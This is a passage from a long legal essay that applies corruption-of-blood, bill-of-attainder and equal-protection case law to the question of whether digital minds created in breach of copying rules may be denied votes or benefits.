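The United States had acted earlier. Article III of the Constitution, as quoted in Justia's *Corruption of the Blood and Forfeiture*, lets Congress set the punishment for treason but adds that "no Attainder of Treason shall work Corruption of Blood ...". The clause covers only treason, but Story notes that Congress later passed a statute under which no criminal conviction would cause corruption of blood or forfeiture of estate.

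In July 1862, during the Civil War, Congress passed a bill to confiscate the property of Confederates. President Abraham Lincoln objected in *Message to Congress* (1862) that it would take their land forever, beyond the lives of the guilty. He admitted the bill involved no formal attainder, but he thought Congress could not escape the clause's limit by imposing the heavier penalty "in a different form". According to *First and Second Confiscation Acts (1861, 1862)*, he would have vetoed the bill if Congress had not first passed a resolution limiting the forfeiture of land to the offender's lifetime. He signed both, but still sent Congress his draft veto message to put his objections on the record.

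In *Attainder of Treason and Confiscation of the Property of Rebels* (1863), W. D. Wilson and Foot denied that the Constitution required this. They argued from the verb "work" that the clause prevented forfeiture only as an automatic consequence of a sentence, so Congress could still take a traitor's land permanently if the sentence expressly said so. They had a motive for this reading, since they hoped rebel property would help pay a war debt of more than a billion dollars. Even they accepted that the Constitution had abolished corruption of blood altogether.

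The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what the lifetime limit meant in *Wallach et al. v. Van Riswick*, a case from its October 1875 term. Charles Wallach, a Confederate officer, owned a lot in Washington. The government seized it and sold it to Van Riswick in 1863. After the war Wallach came home and signed a deed that purported to sell Van Riswick the lot outright, including any rights that would survive Wallach's death. Wallach died in 1872, and his children claimed the lot. Van Riswick could keep it only if the confiscation had left Wallach with something to sell. Otherwise the deed was worthless and the lot passed to the children.

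The children won because the Court held that the confiscation had taken everything from their father, but only for his lifetime. It explained that the framers of the Constitution thought it unjust for innocent children to suffer for an ancestor's offence, and had adopted the clause "for the benefit of the children and heirs alone".

The Court also quoted an English case of 1597, which distinguished a personal disability that lasts for one person's life from a perpetual one that stops his descendants from inheriting. Corruption of blood was perpetual. The distinction does not help a defender of reduced status who proposes that an unlawfully created mind go without a vote for life while its own lawful copies have full rights. In the English case, Parliament had chosen to disable the person with the lifelong disability, and his heir was free of it. The unlawfully created mind is in the heir's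 position, so even a restriction that lasts only for the mind's life has already passed from the offender to somebody else.

### Broader bans in the states and abroad

Many American states have broader bans than the federal one. Most state constitutions prohibit corruption of blood, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Sarah Swan. The Constitutional Law Foundation's *The Stewardship Doctrine* quotes Pennsylvania's ban, which applies to attainder in general and not just for treason, and cites Indiana's, which also prohibits forfeiture of estate. These bans could matter more for digital minds than the federal clause does, because breaching a copying quota would hardly ever be treason.

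Some bans outside the United States do not mention blood or inheritance. Article 13(3) of South Korea's constitution bars unfavourable treatment of a citizen because of something a relative did. Article 5(3) of the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, bars extending punishment to anyone other than the criminal. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

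The Korean ban covers any unfavourable treatment, so a government could not avoid it by arguing that withholding a vote from an unlawfully created mind is a precaution and not a punishment. But it protects only citizens, and it requires the wrongdoer to be a relative, which a firm is not. The Convention requires no relationship between the criminal and the person who suffers, so the creator could be a firm. But the mind would have to show that its reduced status was a punishment, and it would have to count as a human being, because the Convention defines "person" as a human being.

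### The literal reading

Legal scholars disagree about how much the American treason clause forbids. Nicholas Serafin of Santa Clara University, in *The Corruption of Blood as Metaphor* (2025), describes three interpretations: the clause bans only the old common-law penalty, it bans any punishment of children for their parents' wrongs, or it stands for a principle against singling people out because they belong to a stigmatised group.

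Read literally, the clause does not cover reduced status. The creator has not committed treason and may not have been convicted of anything, since a mind's status could be reduced even if nobody ever caught its creator. If the creator is a firm, it could not have been attainted under the old law, because a corporation could not commit treason or felony or suffer corruption of blood.

The broader state bans do not require treason, but the mind still has not lost an inheritance. Corruption of blood blocked only claims that passed through the offender. Wilson and Foot cite a rule about entailed land, which an earlier owner had tied to a particular line of heirs. If a father with entailed land outlived his attainted son, the grandchildren could still take it, because their claim came from the original gift and did not depend on the son. A digital mind's claim to vote would likewise come directly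 from whatever law gives votes to digital minds, not through its creator.

When Lincoln objected to punishing in "a different form", he was comparing two ways of taking land from the families of people who had committed the same offence. His argument bars Congress from imposing the old penalty under a new name. Extending it from a family's loss of a farm to a digital mind's loss of a vote would be a much bigger step. The literal reading would come closest to applying if a state convicted a creator and then barred the creator's digital offspring from inheriting a grandparent's estate.

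Losing the vote is more like what happened to the traitor. Wilson and Foot describe attainder as the loss of all civil rights, listing the rights to vote and hold office first. A mind without the vote would therefore have a disability they associate with the guilty person, although it is as innocent as the grandson. A literal reading cannot address this, because it is limited to whether the legislature has imposed one particular penalty.

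### Punishing children for their parents' wrongs

The reasoning in *Wallach* supports a broader principle, which Amar states as "no child should be punished for the sins of his father". Swan reports that American courts have drawn on this idea to strike down policies that penalised children born outside marriage and the children of undocumented immigrants. The leading Supreme Court cases, *Weber* and *Plyler*, were however formally decided under other parts of the Constitution.

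This principle is easy to apply when the creator resembles a parent. Suppose a couple make a digital mind that combines some of their traits, but fail to post the bond the law requires. If the state denies the mind a vote, it does so because of what the couple did.

The principle's scope is less clear when the creator is a firm, because a company is not usually anybody's parent. If the principle is about families, it does not protect a mind that a firm makes beyond the number its licence allows. But limiting it to families would have odd results. When a thief copies somebody's emulation, the closest thing the copy has to a relative is the original, who is a victim of the crime. A rule about families would protect the couple's digital child but not the stolen copy, though neither did anything wrong.

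The early explanations of the clause do not depend on family ties. James Madison, in *Federalist, no. 43* (1788), wrote that the Constitution kept Congress from extending "the consequences of guilt beyond the person of its author". Story objected that the penalty made innocent people suffer for a guilt "in which they did not, and perhaps could not, participate". A mind that did not exist when its creator broke the law certainly could not have participated. If the ban is meant to protect the innocent, it should not matter whether the guilty party was a parent or a company.

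Still, the principle needs a limit, because the law cannot forbid every burden on the innocent. A heavy fine on a firm may lead to layoffs, and imprisoning a parent separates them from their child. The treason clause itself permits some losses of this kind, as when Wallach's children had no use of the lot while he was alive.

One plausible limit is that the principle covers only losses the law imposes directly on an innocent person. If the state fines a firm and the firm can no longer afford its minds' hardware, the minds suffer because their creator is poorer. They may need help, but the law has not singled them out. A statute that denies the vote to any mind created unlawfully takes something from the mind directly, even if its creator is rich and unpunished. Corruption of blood also acted directly on the grandson, because his grandfather still had a farm to leave and the law stopped the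 grandson from inheriting it. With this limit, the principle would cover reduced status whoever the creator is, provided that the reduced status counts as a punishment.

A government would probably deny that it blames the copies and could say that it is containing the effects of illegal copying. That is easier to believe of a temporary limit on a large group than of a lifelong ban on a single extra mind. The Confiscation Act also had a partly preventive purpose. The Court said that it was meant to weaken the enemy by taking away property that could support the rebellion, and Justia notes that Congress passed it under the war power, not the power to punish treason. Congress still let the land go to the heirs once the offender was dead and could no longer use it to help the rebellion.

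### Protecting parents as well as children

Swan argues that if it is wrong to penalise children for their parents' crimes, it is also wrong to penalise parents for their children's. She applies this to laws that make parents liable for what their children do, whether or not the parents were at fault, and thinks the state constitutions offer a promising way to challenge them. The Constitutional Law Foundation traces the ban on corruption of blood to an old maxim, drawn from the Book of Ezekiel, that a son shall not suffer for his father's iniquity nor a father for his son's.

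This would matter for a mind that somebody else copied. If a legislature applied Shulman and Bostrom's rule of one shared vote to all duplicates, including stolen ones, a thief who made 999 copies of an emulation would leave it with a thousandth of a vote. Swan's argument gives the emulation grounds to complain, although it is not exactly the copies' parent. The argument would be little help to a firm that had to pay for harm its minds caused, because employers already have to pay for many of their employees' wrongs, and few people regard that as corruption of blood.

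Her argument also supports the view that the principle does not depend on children's vulnerability. Parents are adults who can vote and defend themselves in court, so if the ban protects them too, it must be because they did not commit the wrong. That reason also applies to a digital mind that is fully capable from its first moment.

### Marking out a stigmatised group

Serafin prefers the interpretation that concerns groups. He traces corruption of blood to the Roman law of infamy and argues that authorities imposed it for conduct or physical traits considered shameful, as well as for treason. He finds the same idea in American cases on immigration, integration and intermarriage, where courts treated non-white groups as having corrupt blood and excluded them from political life. On his reading, the principle forbids the state to single out "outcast groups", especially those identified by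 a stigmatised physical trait.

The older law of inheritance gives this some support. Under it, several kinds of people besides felons' heirs lacked inheritable blood, including foreigners, children born outside marriage, and children born without what the law regarded as human shape. This was true whether or not they had a criminal ancestor. But lawyers described their blood as missing, not corrupted, so the parallel is imperfect.

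Unlawfully created minds would not obviously be a group of this kind at first. A firm's extra mind may differ from a lawful one only in its paperwork, and people might not despise it. But enforcing a voting ban could change that. Officials would need a register of unlawful minds or some mark in their files, and employers and landlords of computing space might start to check it. If the restriction also passed to every later copy, a large population would soon have inherited a visible legal defect. Serafin thinks the principle is especially relevant when a stigmatised trait passes down the generations and the state threatens children with punishment because of it.

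His reading may therefore permit a short restriction on the first generation of copies but forbid an inherited one. It could also cover laws that the other interpretations do not. If most humans came to regard all digital minds with contempt, a statute that took away those minds' right to vote would single out an outcast group, even though it had nothing to do with any crime.

### Whether a new mind has lost anything

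Someone who accepts the broad principle can still argue that it does not apply to a newly created mind. Corruption of blood took away what heirs would otherwise have had, as when the grandson lost his place in line for a farm. A mind that a firm has just created in breach of its licence has never had a vote or any expectation of one. If the law protects it from deletion and lets it own property, it gains a good deal without losing anything.

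The heirs had no firm claim either, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. While the grandfather was alive, he could sell the farm and leave his grandson nothing. The grandson therefore had only a prospect of inheriting. A child born after the father's attainder lacked even that, because the law had already blocked the line of descent. If a loss requires a prior claim, the penalty did not wrong such a child or any later generation. Yet Story condemned the penalty because it harmed people "however remote they may be in the lineage from the first offender".

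Story measured the loss by comparing the heirs with everyone else. The penalty took from them the "common rights and privileges enjoyed by all other citizens". By that standard, an unlawfully created mind loses a vote if lawful minds of the same kind have one, even if it never had a vote itself. In the same way, a child born after the attainder lost the farm despite never having been in line to inherit it.

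Amar's remarks on slavery support the same conclusion. He asks how anyone could justify enslaving a captive's children, including those not yet born, even if one accepts the fiction that the captive was lawfully enslaved in war. Those children had never been legally free, so under the prior-claim argument they lost nothing at birth. Yet Amar describes slavery as corrupting the blood of all the captives. Reduced status could be far milder than slavery, but the example shows that a person can suffer this kind of wrong without first having the right that the law denies them.

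The argument about prior claims has some force where lawful minds have no entitlement to compare with. If no digital mind may vote, an unlawful one has not lost a vote. If the state hands out scarce copying permits by lottery, a mind excluded from the lottery has lost only a chance at a permit. The comparison is also less clear if legislators write the basic rule and the exception together. A statute might let a digital mind vote only if its creator had a permit, which would make lawful origin a qualification for voting, like age or residence. But this is only a difference in drafting. Parliament could have written the law of inheritance so that land passed to the descendants of loyal subjects, and the grandson would have been no better off.

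Comparing the mind with others still leaves one difference. If his father had stayed loyal, the grandson would have existed and inherited the farm, whereas the extra mind would not have existed if the firm had kept to its licence.

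## Bills of attainder: when a statute punishes without trial

Common-law attainder followed a court's sentence, but Parliament could also condemn people by passing an act. Lawyers called the act a bill of attainder if it imposed death and a bill of pains and penalties if it imposed a lesser punishment. The US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder covers both kinds. Section 9 of Article I applies the ban to Congress, and section 10 applies it to the states.

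Some of the old penalties closely resemble reduced status. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court cited one English act that took away the right to vote and another, from the reign of Richard II, that barred the condemned person's sons from Parliament. It also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a legislature able to disfranchise citizens "by general descriptions" could soon confine the votes to "a small number of partisans". Although a faction can try to win elections by making copies of digital minds, a governing party could also try to win them by declaring its opponents' copies unlawful.

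### Identification, punishment and the lack of a trial

A challenger has to show that a law singles out particular people or groups and punishes them without a judicial trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder* names only singling out and punishment as the main criteria, since a statute hardly ever comes with a trial and most of the argument is about those two.

A bill of attainder can punish people without naming them. Missouri's constitution of 1865 required clergymen, lawyers, teachers and others to swear that they had never supported the Confederacy or sympathised with those who did. A Catholic priest named Cummings preached without taking the oath, and a court fined him $500 and ordered him to jail until he paid. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Cummings v. The State of Missouri* (1867). It held that a bill of attainder may condemn a whole class,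 and that Missouri's condemned everyone who could not truthfully take the oath.

Missouri argued that it had only set a qualification for certain jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a qualification must concern a person's fitness, and that a man who had once left the state to avoid the draft could still be fit to administer the sacraments. It added that attaching an impossible condition to a right amounts to denying the right. Both points count against a statute that lets a digital mind vote only if its creator had a permit. The permit has no bearing on whether the mind can vote sensibly, and the mind cannot obtain one retroactively. A state could answer that its rule concerns the size of the electorate, not fitness, but then it could not defend the rule as an ordinary qualification like age.

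*United States v. Lovett* (1946), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is a clear example of punishment without trial. In 1943 Congressman Martin Dies accused thirty-nine federal employees of belonging to Communist front organisations. A House subcommittee heard the accused in secret without their lawyers, wrote its own definition of "subversive activity", and found three of them guilty of it. The House then added a clause to a spending bill to stop the three men's pay. The Senate once voted 69 to 0 against a version of the bill with the clause, but it gave way because the government needed the money for the war. The Court held that the clause severely punished the men by permanently barring them from government jobs, and that the secret hearing was no substitute for a trial with a jury and a lawyer, under a law already in force.

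In *Brown*, the Court held that a preventive measure can count as punishment. Archie Brown was a San Francisco dockworker and an open Communist whose local union elected him to its executive board three years running. A 1959 statute made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party, or anyone who had left it within five years, to hold such a post. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes. Brown was sentenced to six months in prison, though nobody had accused him of proposing one. The government argued that it was preventing future harm, not punishing past acts. The Court answered that imprisonment is punishment even though society uses it partly to prevent future harm.

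Under the Court's ruling, Congress could still keep dangerous people out of union office by barring anyone with specified characteristics and leaving the courts to decide who had them. But Congress could not decide for itself that Communists had those characteristics, because party members do not all share the party's aims.

A legislature that cancels copies' votes because it expects them to support their creators would be making a similar judgment. Its prediction may be better founded, since a new copy has the same opinions as its original. But the Court objected to Congress making the judgment at all, and said it took no position on whether Communists were likely to start political strikes.

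### Three tests of punishment

A law can be unwelcome without being a punishment. After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he made an agreement with a federal official under which his White House tapes would eventually be destroyed. Congress responded with a statute that placed his tapes and papers in government custody. The statute named Nixon, and he challenged it as a bill of attainder.

He lost. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court called him "a legitimate class of one". Other recent presidents' papers were already safe in libraries, and the same act set up a commission to study what to do about the records of future officials. The Court then applied three tests of punishment:

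- The historical test asks whether legislatures have traditionally used this kind of burden to punish. The Court listed death, imprisonment, banishment, punitive confiscation and exclusion from an occupation.
- The functional test asks whether the law, given the type and severity of the burden, can reasonably be said to serve a purpose other than punishment.
- The motivational test asks whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

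The statute on Nixon's papers and tapes provided compensation for any property it took and preserved evidence for the Watergate trials, and the committee reports on it did not condemn him.

A voting ban on unlawfully created minds would do worse on the historical test. Besides the acts cited in *Brown*, *Cummings* mentions a statute of George I that barred people from voting if they held office without taking certain oaths. But *Cummings* refers to rights "previously enjoyed", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Carskadon* (1872) also concerned the loss of "an existing right". Cancelling the registration of copies who can already vote is therefore easier to call punishment than refusing to register copies who have never been able to vote.

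The functional test depends on whether a law serves a real purpose other than punishment, so the number of copies matters. Keeping 300,000 copies from overturning an election is such a purpose, but a lifelong ban on a firm's one extra mind would do little except warn other firms. The motivational test would rarely decide a case, because a few angry speeches do not prove what a whole legislature intended.

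### Whether a law can punish someone it does not blame

The state's more basic argument is that nobody is accusing these minds of anything. Priests, civil servants and union officials lost their positions for what they had supposedly done or believed, whereas an unlawfully created mind loses its vote for what somebody else did. FindLaw's *Bills of Attainder and Ex Post Facto Laws Under the Constitution* lists the targets' own past conduct as a feature of a bill of attainder, and on that definition reduced status would fall outside the ban.

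Justice Felix Frankfurter took a similarly narrow view in *Lovett*. He agreed that the three employees should win but denied that the clause against them was a bill of attainder. He wrote that punishment presupposes an offence for which the state exacts retribution, and that the statute had not declared the men guilty of one. Only one other justice joined him. The majority thought that a law could punish without declaring anyone guilty, although it also believed that Congress had judged these men guilty.

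The minds have a fair reply in the history. The sons whom Richard II's act kept out of Parliament lost their place because someone else was condemned. *Cummings* also quotes Chief Justice John Marshall on a Georgia law that cancelled earlier land grants and so took land from a later buyer named Fletcher. Marshall objected that Fletcher was losing his estate "for a crime not committed by himself", and said that a bill of attainder could not lawfully do this. In *Nixon* the Court described *Brown* as covering burdens on a "blameworthy or tainted individual". The Court meant people with suspect associations, but "tainted" also fairly describes how the law would treat an unlawfully created mind.

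It would also be perverse if a legislature could avoid the ban by punishing people whose innocence nobody disputed. Still, no Supreme Court decision squarely applies the clause to people penalised only for someone else's offence, and a judge who shared Frankfurter's view could rule for the state.

### Lost benefits and the power to comply

The state has a stronger case when it withholds money. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The United States deported him for this in 1956 and stopped his old-age benefits, as a statute required in such cases. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), a divided Supreme Court upheld the termination, reasoning that the government had merely denied him a benefit he had no contractual right to. The Heritage Foundation's *Can Congress Punish People?* makes the same distinction, treating exclusion from employment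 as punishment but not the withholding of such a benefit.

On this approach, the state takes much less legal risk by denying unlawfully created minds a basic income than by denying them a vote, though losing the income might hurt a mind without savings more. Courts have paid some attention to how much a claimant depends on the money. In 2010 a federal appeals court allowed Congress to cut off funds to the community group ACORN, which got only about a tenth of its money from the federal government. A mind that relied on the basic income for all its running costs could argue that its case was different.

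A ban on copying falls somewhere between the two. If a digital accountant earns its living by running ten copies at once, the ban looks somewhat like excluding it from an occupation, but it could still work as a single accountant.

*Selective Service v. Minnesota PIRG* (1984) also favoured the government, but its reasoning helps unlawfully created minds, which cannot change how they were created. Congress had denied federal financial aid to male students who failed to register for the draft. The Supreme Court found no bill of attainder, partly because a student could regain eligibility by registering late. It contrasted these students with the people in *Cummings*, who could not undo their past support for the Confederacy.

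An unlawfully created mind resembles the second group, the former rebels, because it cannot change its past. A legislature could give it a way to regain full status, for instance by restoring its vote once somebody paid the bond its creator had failed to post. If only the creator were allowed to pay, the mind's status would depend on the person who broke the law. If the mind could pay in instalments from its own earnings, the state could rely on *Selective Service* with more confidence, though the mind would be paying its creator's debt.

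### Attainder claims by companies

Recent attainder claims by companies show how courts treat claimants that are not human. The best known concerns TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A 2024 statute named TikTok and required ByteDance to sell it or lose access to the American market. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the law singled TikTok out but found no punishment under any of the three tests.

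TikTok compared the law to confiscation and to a ban on practising a profession. The court thought it was closer to the rules that keep companies out of certain lines of business, which courts have long allowed. TikTok could return at any time if ByteDance sold it, and the court quoted *Selective Service* on this point. Under the functional test, the court asked only whether the burden was so disproportionate that it "belies any purported nonpunitive goals", and the law easily passed as a way to remove a security risk.

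Steilen (2024), a law professor who filed a brief supporting TikTok, had argued from the American colonies' experience of attainder that the law was both specific and punitive, but did not persuade the judges. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025 but considered only freedom of speech, so the attainder ruling stayed in place.

The D.C. Circuit has never decided whether the clause protects companies. It assumes so, but stresses how companies differ from "living, breathing human beings". It did this in 2018 when it rejected a claim by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian software company whose products Congress had ordered federal agencies to stop using.

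Read literally, that phrase would group a digital mind with companies, because neither breathes. But the difference presumably matters because a company has no life of its own to ruin. Selling a subsidiary costs shareholders money, whereas a person expelled from a profession or from political life suffers personally. A digital mind with interests of its own would suffer personally too, so the reason for treating laws against companies more leniently does not extend to it. Until a court accepts this, a legislature could cite the TikTok case and argue that limits on digital minds are a form of business regulation.

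### Three sample statutes

Suppose a faction has made its 300,000 copies in breach of the quota, and the legislature cancels the votes of "all minds created in the March incident". This statute identifies its targets as clearly as a list of names would, because nobody can join or leave the group. It provides no trial at which a copy that officials had wrongly included could prove that it was made lawfully in April. Whether the statute is a bill of attainder would then depend on whether losing the vote is a punishment.

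The state would rely on *Nixon* and the TikTok case, in which courts let Congress address an urgent problem by naming one party and cover similar cases with general rules. But Nixon kept access to his papers and TikTok could be sold, while these copies would lose a basic political right with no way to recover it. A court that recognised them as persons would probably strike down a statute that made the loss permanent. A suspension for one election, while the legislature wrote general rules, would be easier to defend.

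A second statute bars any mind made in breach of the quota after next January from ever voting. None of those minds exist when the legislature passes it. The legislature has described a characteristic and left others to decide who has it, which is what *Brown* requires. In *Cummings*, by contrast, people's past acts had already fixed who would suffer. A court might look more closely if the definition fitted only one laboratory that everyone knew was about to break the rules. Otherwise this statute would probably survive, even though it could disfranchise far more minds than the first.

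The Bill of Attainder Clause is mainly about which branch of government judges particular people, so a general rule can be very unfair without being a bill of attainder. The Court said in *Nixon* that the clause was not meant as "a variant of the equal protection doctrine".

The third statute has the same rule as the second, but no mind loses its vote until a judge has held a hearing on its origin. The state must prove the breach, and the mind has a lawyer, sees the evidence and can appeal. The burden of proof is important. One of the Court's objections in *Cummings* was that the oath made people prove their own innocence, which would be especially hard for a digital mind. A copy of an accountant remembers the accountant's career, but it doesn't know whether the firm that copied her had any permits left.

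A hearing like this makes the statute even less likely to be a bill of attainder. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring certain Communist organisations to register with the government. The Court later explained in *Brown* that the law used a general definition and provided a full hearing with judicial review. The law also let an organisation avoid registration by changing its activities, but the third statute has no similar provision.

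The hearing would protect lawfully created minds from clerical mistakes, but it wouldn't help a mind whose creator broke the law, because the judge would consider only what the creator did. The mind would lose even if it proved that it had harmed nobody, or that it meant to vote against its creator's party. The common law had the same defect, since even a fair trial of the traitor in Story's example would not have saved the grandson's farm.

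Lawyers in *Ex parte Garland*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same day as *Cummings*, described a law close to the third statute. According to the Court's report of their argument, they imagined an act requiring every heir to swear, before taking an estate, that his ancestor had not been attainted of treason. They said the act would violate the ban on corruption of blood because its only possible purpose would be to make heirs answer for their ancestors.

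## Penalising children for how they came to be

A general rule with fair hearings would probably survive the ban on bills of attainder, even if it took the vote from thousands of innocent minds. Those minds would have a better argument under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which also covers general rules. The closest cases concern children whom states treated worse because of something their parents had done.

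### The argument from responsibility

The argument is that a legal burden should bear some relation to what the person carrying it has done, and that children are not responsible for their parents' conduct and cannot change it, so a state may not burden children in order to influence their parents. The usual authority is *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1972), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that "no child is responsible for his birth" and that penalising the child is an ineffectual and unjust way to deter the parent.

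Those are separate complaints. Whether a penalty is ineffectual is a question of fact, and the answer may vary by penalty, but a penalty that did deter parents would still be unjust. The Court confirmed this ten years later in a case about immigrant children in Texas, when it said a state could not direct the burden of a parent's misconduct at the children even if it found this expedient. This matters for digital minds because cancelling copies' votes might deter creators very well.

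The premise about responsibility would rule out too many laws if it covered every legal burden. In his dissent in the Texas case, the Supreme Court's *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that states often classify people by things they did not choose, such as mental illness or the county they live in. A blind person cannot get a driving licence, but not because anyone blames them for being blind. So the premise must cover only burdens that a state imposes because somebody did wrong. Reduced status is such a burden, since a mind would have it only because its creator broke a rule.

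The premise that children are innocent of their parents' wrongdoing applies at least as well to an unlawfully created mind, because it did not exist when its creator decided to break the law. The exception is a copy made by a digital mind that unlawfully copies itself. In *Plyler*, Justice Lewis Powell said that the case would have been different if a minor old enough to be responsible had entered the country on his own initiative. A copy that remembers planning the breach, and would do it again, is more like that minor than like an infant.

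As with corruption of blood, the argument applies to adults as well as children, because a man of forty is no more responsible for being born outside marriage than a child is.

### Workers' compensation and children born outside marriage

PastPaperHero's *Weber v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co., 406 U.S. 164 (1972)*, a summary for law students, reports that the case arose when Henry Clyde Stokes died in Louisiana in June 1967 of injuries from an accident at work. He had four children with his wife, who was in a mental hospital, and two with Willie Mae Weber, who lived with him. Quimbee's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* explains that because Stokes was still married, Louisiana law did not let him marry Weber or formally acknowledge their children.

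Under the state's compensation law, unacknowledged children could claim only what was left after the legitimate children had received their benefits. Stokes's four legitimate children received the maximum benefits, so nothing was left for the other two.

The Court ruled for Weber's children by eight votes to one. It did not question the state's interest in protecting marriage, but it rejected the idea that people would avoid affairs because their future children might not receive workers' compensation.

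The compensation in *Weber* came out of a limited sum, so the case is more like a basic income fund than it first appears. If six children shared the maximum equally instead of four, each of the first four would get a sixth instead of a quarter, losing a third of their money. Louisiana still could not exclude the other two, even though the first four were just as innocent. A state that paid nothing to unlawfully created minds would therefore need a better reason than that equal payments would leave less for everyone else.

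One difference is that Stokes did not have two more children to collect their benefits, and nobody in the case had to worry that a ruling for the children would lead other men to have 300,000 children for that purpose.

### Immigrant children in Texas schools

In May 1975 Texas stopped paying for the schooling of children who had not been "legally admitted" to the United States, and let school districts refuse to enrol them. The district in Tyler kept teaching these children for free until 1977, when it began to charge full tuition. A group of children of Mexican origin sued, and in June 1982 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four.

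Texas argued that the children were not persons "within its jurisdiction", the phrase in the Equal Protection Clause. The Court replied that anyone subject to a state's laws is within its jurisdiction, whether or not they entered the country lawfully. The harder question was how good a reason the state needed for treating the children differently.

American courts usually uphold a law that treats groups differently if the distinction bears a fair relation to a legitimate public purpose. They apply a much stricter test, called strict scrutiny, if the law burdens a fundamental right or a "suspect class", such as a racial group. The state must then show that it has precisely tailored the distinction to a compelling interest. For some other distinctions, courts apply an intermediate test, which requires the distinction to further a substantial interest.

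In *Plyler*, the Court required the Texas law to further a substantial goal because the law imposed a "lifetime hardship" on children who were not accountable for their status. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny, reasoning that education is not a fundamental right and that unlawful immigrants are not a suspect class, partly because people usually join that group voluntarily.

Texas gave three reasons for denying free schooling to children who were in the country unlawfully. It wanted to discourage unlawful immigration, but the evidence showed that families came for jobs and hardly ever for free schools. It wanted to protect the quality of its schools, but could not show that excluding these children would improve them. It also argued that these children were less likely than others to stay in Texas and use their education there. The Court answered that many would stay indefinitely and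 some would become citizens.

The ruling has limits. The majority accepted that a state may withhold benefits from adults who are in the country because of their own unlawful conduct. It emphasised how much a person loses by never learning to read, and it left open whether a clear policy from Congress might have helped Texas's case. Burger predicted that the decision would "likely stand for little beyond the results in these particular cases".

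Burger also denied that Texas had penalised anyone for what their parents did. The state had excluded the children because they themselves were in the country unlawfully, and their siblings born in the United States went to school for free. A defender of reduced status could similarly say that the law classifies a mind by its own lack of a licence, not by its creator's offence.

This works less well for digital minds. Federal law forbade the immigrant children to be in the country, and they could in principle comply by leaving. A rule on making minds forbids something the creator does, so the mind doesn't break it by continuing to run. A legislature could make it an offence for a mind to run without a licence, but the mind could comply only by ceasing to exist.

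The dissent also asked why innocence should protect the children from losing their schooling when it did not protect them from deportation, which might be a worse penalty. The majority held that a person whom the government may expel still has a right to equal protection until they leave. For a digital mind, the counterpart of deportation might be deletion. A government that claimed it could certainly deny these minds a vote because it could have deleted them would be repeating an argument that failed for Texas.

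### Whether *Plyler* will last

*Plyler* still appears to be binding in 2026, but the Heritage Foundation's *Every State Should Challenge Plyler v. Doe* urges the Supreme Court to overturn it. The paper reports that six states introduced legislation or a rule on the schooling of unlawful immigrants in 2025. It cites the majority's admission that undocumented status is not immutable, because it results from "conscious, indeed unlawful, action". That action was the parents', however, and the opinion goes on to say that the children have little control over their status.

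In 1994, California's voters approved Proposition 187, which would have kept unlawful immigrants out of public schools and universities. A federal court blocked it, and a later governor settled the lawsuit.

If the Court overruled *Plyler*, unlawfully created minds would lose some support but might keep their main argument. Burger, dissenting, thought it "grossly misleading" to compare the Texas children with children born outside marriage, because Texas had not disadvantaged anyone for their status at birth. Reduced legal status would disadvantage a mind for its status at creation, so a judge could agree with his whole dissent and still think that *Weber* protects a mind made without a permit.

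### When unequal shares survived

The Court has not always required equality for children born outside marriage. Two inheritance cases, six years apart, had similar facts and opposite results.

Rita Vincent was born in Louisiana in 1962. Her parents were not married, but they acknowledged her before a notary as her father's child. Her father lived with her and her mother until he died in 1968 without a will. Louisiana gave his property to his brothers and sisters and nothing to Rita. In *Labine v. Vincent* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four.

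Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion relied mainly on states' power to regulate family life and inheritance. Black added that Louisiana had not put an "insurmountable barrier" in Rita's way. Her father could have left her a third of his property in a will, married her mother, or stated in the acknowledgement that he wished to make her legitimate. Justice William Brennan dissented, calling the rule a relic of prejudices that punished "hapless and innocent children" along with their parents.

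The Illinois case concerned Deta Mona Trimble, whose father, Sherman Gordon, was killed in Chicago in 1974. A court had declared him her father and ordered him to pay $15 a week for her support. He left a Plymouth car worth about $2,500 and no will. Without a will, Illinois let children born outside marriage inherit from their mothers but not from their fathers, so the court recognised Gordon's parents and siblings as his heirs. In *Trimble v. Gordon* (1977), the Supreme Court struck the law down, again by five votes to four.

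Justice Powell wrote that a state may not try to influence adults "by imposing sanctions on the children born of their illegitimate relationships". He took more seriously the state's worry about false claims, since it can be hard to prove who a dead man's children are. But Deta Mona had a court order establishing who her father was, and Illinois still excluded her from inheriting. The state had not considered any option between excluding every such child and investigating every claim.

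Powell also dismissed the point about the will, which had been so important in *Labine*. If Gordon had written a will, the court would not have had to decide what happens without one. The steps that Black listed in *Labine* were ones that only Rita's father could have taken. Similarly, a digital mind could not itself meet the condition in a rule that restores its entitlements only if its creator pays an overdue bond.

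The test in *Trimble* came from *Mathews v. Lucas*, decided the year before. *Lucas* concerned Social Security payments to children who had depended on a worker who died. The law presumed that legitimate children and some others had been dependent, but required the rest to prove it. The Court upheld the law because it was "carefully tuned to alternative considerations". In *Lalli v. Lalli* (1978), it also upheld a New York rule that let children born outside marriage inherit from their fathers only if a court had established paternity while the father was alive.

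Except in *Labine*, whose deferential approach *Trimble* largely abandoned, the Supreme Court upheld unequal treatment of children born outside marriage when it was based on a relevant fact about the claimant, such as whether a child had depended on the dead worker, and at least some of these children could qualify. The Court struck it down when the state excluded the whole category to express disapproval of the parents or to avoid examining individual cases.

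For digital minds, this would allow a state to require proof that a claimant to a basic income exists, runs separately from its original and has not already claimed under another name. An unlawfully created mind might have more trouble documenting this than a lawful one, and the state could ask it for more evidence. But once the mind had shown it was a separate individual with the same needs as a lawful mind, the state could no longer cite doubts about its claim to justify a lower payment.

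### Birthright citizenship

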